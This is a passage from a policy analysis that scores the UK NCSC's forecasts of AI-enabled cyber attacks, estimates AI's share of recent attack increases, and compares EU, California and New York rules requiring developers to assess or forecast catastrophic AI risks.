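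Probabilities also change when other people repeat them. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes a June 2026 lecture in which Horne called it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old technology in critical infrastructure. RUSI, which hosted the lecture, wrote "likely" in its summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which lowers the range to 55–75 percent. A November headline on the agency's own website, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), has no probability word and describes the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years. Printing the percentage beside the word would prevent most of these changes.

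Even on a fixed probability scale, a forecast can be too obvious to be informative. Five of the seven probability judgments in the May 2025 summary are "almost certain." One of them is that poor security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, and it is hard to imagine that being false.

### What held, what missed and what nobody can score

The NCSC did well at forecasting how attackers would use AI. In May 2025, it thought it highly likely that through 2027 AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack. The trade association techUK reports in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that none of the AI use the agency had seen in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 88 percent of incidents among large organizations began in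 one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. The agency was assessing its own forecast, and "new class" is somewhat open to interpretation, but the other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion.

Its forecast that AI tools would spread also held. Anyone can now download autonomous hacking tools such as Artex and Cairn for free. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, citing an NCSC statement, reports that attackers combine such tools with cheap open models or buy illegal access to closed ones. The agency had also been almost certain that most groups outside the most capable states would repurpose existing models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that even Russian hackers have been adapting open models instead of building their own.

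The January 2024 judgment that help with malware would go only to capable attackers appears to have been wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to build working malware without Claude. One such case contradicts "restricted to," although a forecast made with 80–90 percent confidence should sometimes be wrong. The table's forecast of "moderate uplift" for novices was closer.

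The agency also expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, or deceiving people into giving up information or access. This now looks doubtful. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used AI to make attack tools, more than for any other purpose. But this figure measures use, and people can use AI often for something it barely improves. Requests for malware are also easier to spot than requests for phishing emails, which can look ordinary, so Anthropic probably missed more of the phishing. Attackers who want code may also prefer Claude to other models.

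The forecast on fully automated advanced attacks is still unresolved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, while people made a few key decisions in each intrusion. This fits the NCSC's view that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. The autonomous tools of autumn 2026 need less supervision but carry out simpler attacks. Claude Mythos Preview has carried out AISI's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, but the network had no active defenders. A forecaster today would probably give a figure above 35 percent.

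The deadline is also unclear because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. The January 2024 assessment has the same flaw. It covers "the next two years," but many of its judgments run only "to 2025."

Other forecasts are too vague to score. Nobody can determine whether critical systems have become "more vulnerable" without a measure of vulnerability. The judgment that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks sounds easier to check, since the NCSC counts incidents every year. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives the count of nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2025 as 204, more than double the 89 of the year before. The newest figures look quite different:

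| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents that needed the NCSC's help | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6 percent, but nationally significant incidents fell by 61 percent. A reader could use the 2025 count to argue that the forecast was right and the 2026 count to argue that attacks had become less serious.

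The fall may not be real. In April 2026, Horne described the number of incidents as "fairly steady," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. If the previous year's rate of about four a week had continued, the NCSC would have had about 130 nationally significant incidents by then, well over the final total of 80. Horne may have been talking about all incidents, not just nationally significant ones, or the agency may have changed how it grades them. Until the NCSC explains the difference, the series is a poor basis for a forecast.

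Even a reliable count would not show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast was about AI's contribution. When the count doubled in 2025, the agency had not yet faced an attack initiated by AI, according to Tech Digest's *Serious cyberattacks increase 50% in past year, UK security agency says* (2025). People could still have used AI to prepare those attacks, but the doubling is little evidence that they did.

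The forecasts for 2028 have similar problems. Constantin reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use "AI-powered malware" in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. If the term includes any malware written with AI's help, this may already have happened without anyone noticing. If it means malware that consults an AI model while it runs, the forecast is a much stronger claim. The agency could fix this by stating what evidence would count, whether a failed attack is enough, and which day in 2028 is the deadline.

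The first assessment also assumed that there would be no breakthrough in AI, and that assumption should be re-examined. In January 2024, the agency's then head, Lindy Cameron, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary, not revolutionary," as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*. In December 2026, the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Both descriptions can be right, because attackers can use old techniques much faster. But a forecast that assumes no breakthrough should come with a second that assumes one, because people will need a forecast most if a breakthrough happens.

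### How much of the rise is due to AI

In late November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes autonomous tools that search the internet for exposed systems and quickly try weak passwords. These tools can find weaknesses in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Some attacks broke into organizations' systems or disrupted their work. The agency mentioned several incidents but gave no rate to compare with earlier months, and its annual figures stop at the end of August.

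Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator was notified of 830 breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. If attacks without AI continued at the spring rate and AI caused the whole increase, AI would account for about 87 percent of the October reports.

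That is a high estimate, because the increase could have other causes. When attackers break into one supplier, hundreds of its customers may each have to file a report. News coverage may lead companies to look for breaches they would have missed. A newly published flaw in common software can also set off a wave of attacks, whether people or AI found it. In late October, AI-assisted research revealed two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If criminals exploit such flaws without using AI themselves, AI has contributed to the attacks but given the attackers no uplift.

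The FBI's warnings support the British account but do not measure the increase. UA.News reports that the bureau found attackers using AI penetration-testing tools at unprecedented speed. Newsweek (December 2026) reports that the FBI added on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Similar reports from three countries make a local cause less likely, but the agencies share information, so their reports are not fully independent.

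Investigators could estimate AI's share better by comparing attacks that the new tools automate with attacks they don't. Suppose reported break-ins through exposed services rise from 100 to 300 a month after the tools appear, while reported thefts by employees rise from 50 to 60. If the 20 percent rise in thefts reflects better reporting, and reporting of break-ins improved equally, break-ins would have reached about 120 anyway. The other 180, or 60 percent of the new total, would be the estimate of AI's effect. Investigators could then check logs of the break-ins for signs of automation, such as thousands of varied attempts within minutes.

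Even then, the result would differ from the uplift that a trial measures, because automation probably affects the number of attempts more than the success rate. An attacker who makes 20 times as many attempts at half the success rate will break into ten times as many systems. A forecaster who used only uplift trials would miss that increase.

Changes in the law will make the counts harder to compare over time. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate new sectors, so more organizations would have to report and the number of reports would rise. The NCSC could keep the trend visible by publishing a separate count for the organizations that already had to report.

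### Europe asks developers for dates

The European Union makes its own forecasts and also requires them from developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with weapons and cyber attacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show that they comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

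Under that chapter, a developer defines tiers of risk, at least partly by what its models can do, and includes at least one tier that its models have not reached. It must then estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer may use surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. It must explain its reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties.

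This is close to the forecast a developer needs to start building safeguards on time. It also goes further than Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which gave no dates for the next threshold.

The code also requires developers to test their models with suitable methods, and it lists human uplift studies among the options. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, for insufficient testing, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. To account for past accuracy properly, a developer would have to record its forecasts and score them.

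The public may never see the forecasts, because developers send their full frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could still score the forecasts itself. If developers gave 80 percent ranges for the dates of 20 tier crossings, about 16 of the actual dates should fall inside them. If only eight did, the office would know to ask for wider ranges or earlier safeguards.

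Developers could manipulate these scores, because each defines its own tiers and judges when a model has reached them. A company could make a forecast of "not before 2028" come true by redefining the tier in 2027. The AI Office could prevent this by scoring each forecast against the definition in force when the developer made it.

The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them with fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A wrong forecast is not in itself a violation. This is sensible, because a developer fined for every error would give ranges too wide to be useful.

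### California and New York ask for assessments

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests whether a model has reached them and decides on safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

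The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Deciding whether a risk is foreseeable involves a judgment about the future, but the law does not require a probability or a date. Two developers could publish the same test results, reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is material, and both comply.

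Under the definition, a developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Those other sources serve as a baseline, somewhat like a control group, so a developer cannot argue that its model adds nothing to what a competitor's model already provides. The exclusion covers only information. A model that finds a user's mistake in a photograph of an experiment gives help that no public document contains, even if every fact behind the advice is public.

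New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

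| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds or risk tiers | Required | Required | Required |
| Forecast of when a model will go beyond the current tier | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives the main documents | The AI Office, with a public summary where needed | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

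Europe asks developers for the more useful forecast but lets them keep it largely private. The American states require developers to publish documents, but these need not contain a forecast. A state could easily combine the two approaches by requiring developers to publish the date ranges they already give the AI Office, with any dangerous technical details removed.

### Shared evidence and public money

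Governments also assess the evidence together. More than 30 countries and international organizations back the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts help write it. The 2026 edition came out on February 3, after two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

On biological weapons, the report relies more on risks that developers could not rule out than on any measured effect. It notes that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices make such weapons. The October update had already highlighted these decisions. The report adds that material obstacles remain, though it is hard to tell how much they still hold attackers back. It gives no estimate of its own for the probability of an attack.

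This is a fair reading of what was known at the time, but the companies' precautions show only that the companies were uncertain, and are not independent evidence of uplift. If a government justifies a precaution by citing the report, which cites the companies, the same few trials can look like three separate pieces of evidence. The 2026 edition also came out too early to cover the Active Site trial or Zhang and colleagues' study. An annual report will often miss such results, which is a good reason to publish updates between editions.

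The International AI Safety Report calls the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting may leave them unprepared when harm comes. Stated probabilities would help officials weigh these risks, as they help developers.

The British government has committed money without waiting for firm evidence. In autumn 2026, it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up medical research with AI and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It is part of a wider £165 million initiative.

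Cyber defense has received more money. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* lists five sums totaling £314 million: £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a center to find vulnerabilities, £60 million for the first phase of an automated national defense called Cyber Shield, £40 million for a unit to deal with uncontrolled AI agents, and £24 million for public-sector defenses. The government announced much of this in October, before the NCSC published its forecasts for 2028. Ministers had other evidence by then, including AISI's finding that AI's cyber abilities were doubling about every four months. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they cited this finding in an April letter to businesses.

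A small share of the biosecurity money could greatly improve the forecasts. If costs rose in proportion to the trial's size, a version of the Active Site trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost about £6 million, or 6 percent of the lab's public funding.

The lab's funding also creates a conflict of interest. If the companies pay the full £200 million, two-thirds of the lab's money will come from developers whose models it may have to assess. The government could pay for uplift trials entirely from the public share and have researchers register each trial before it starts. It could also commit to publishing the results whether or not they suit the companies.
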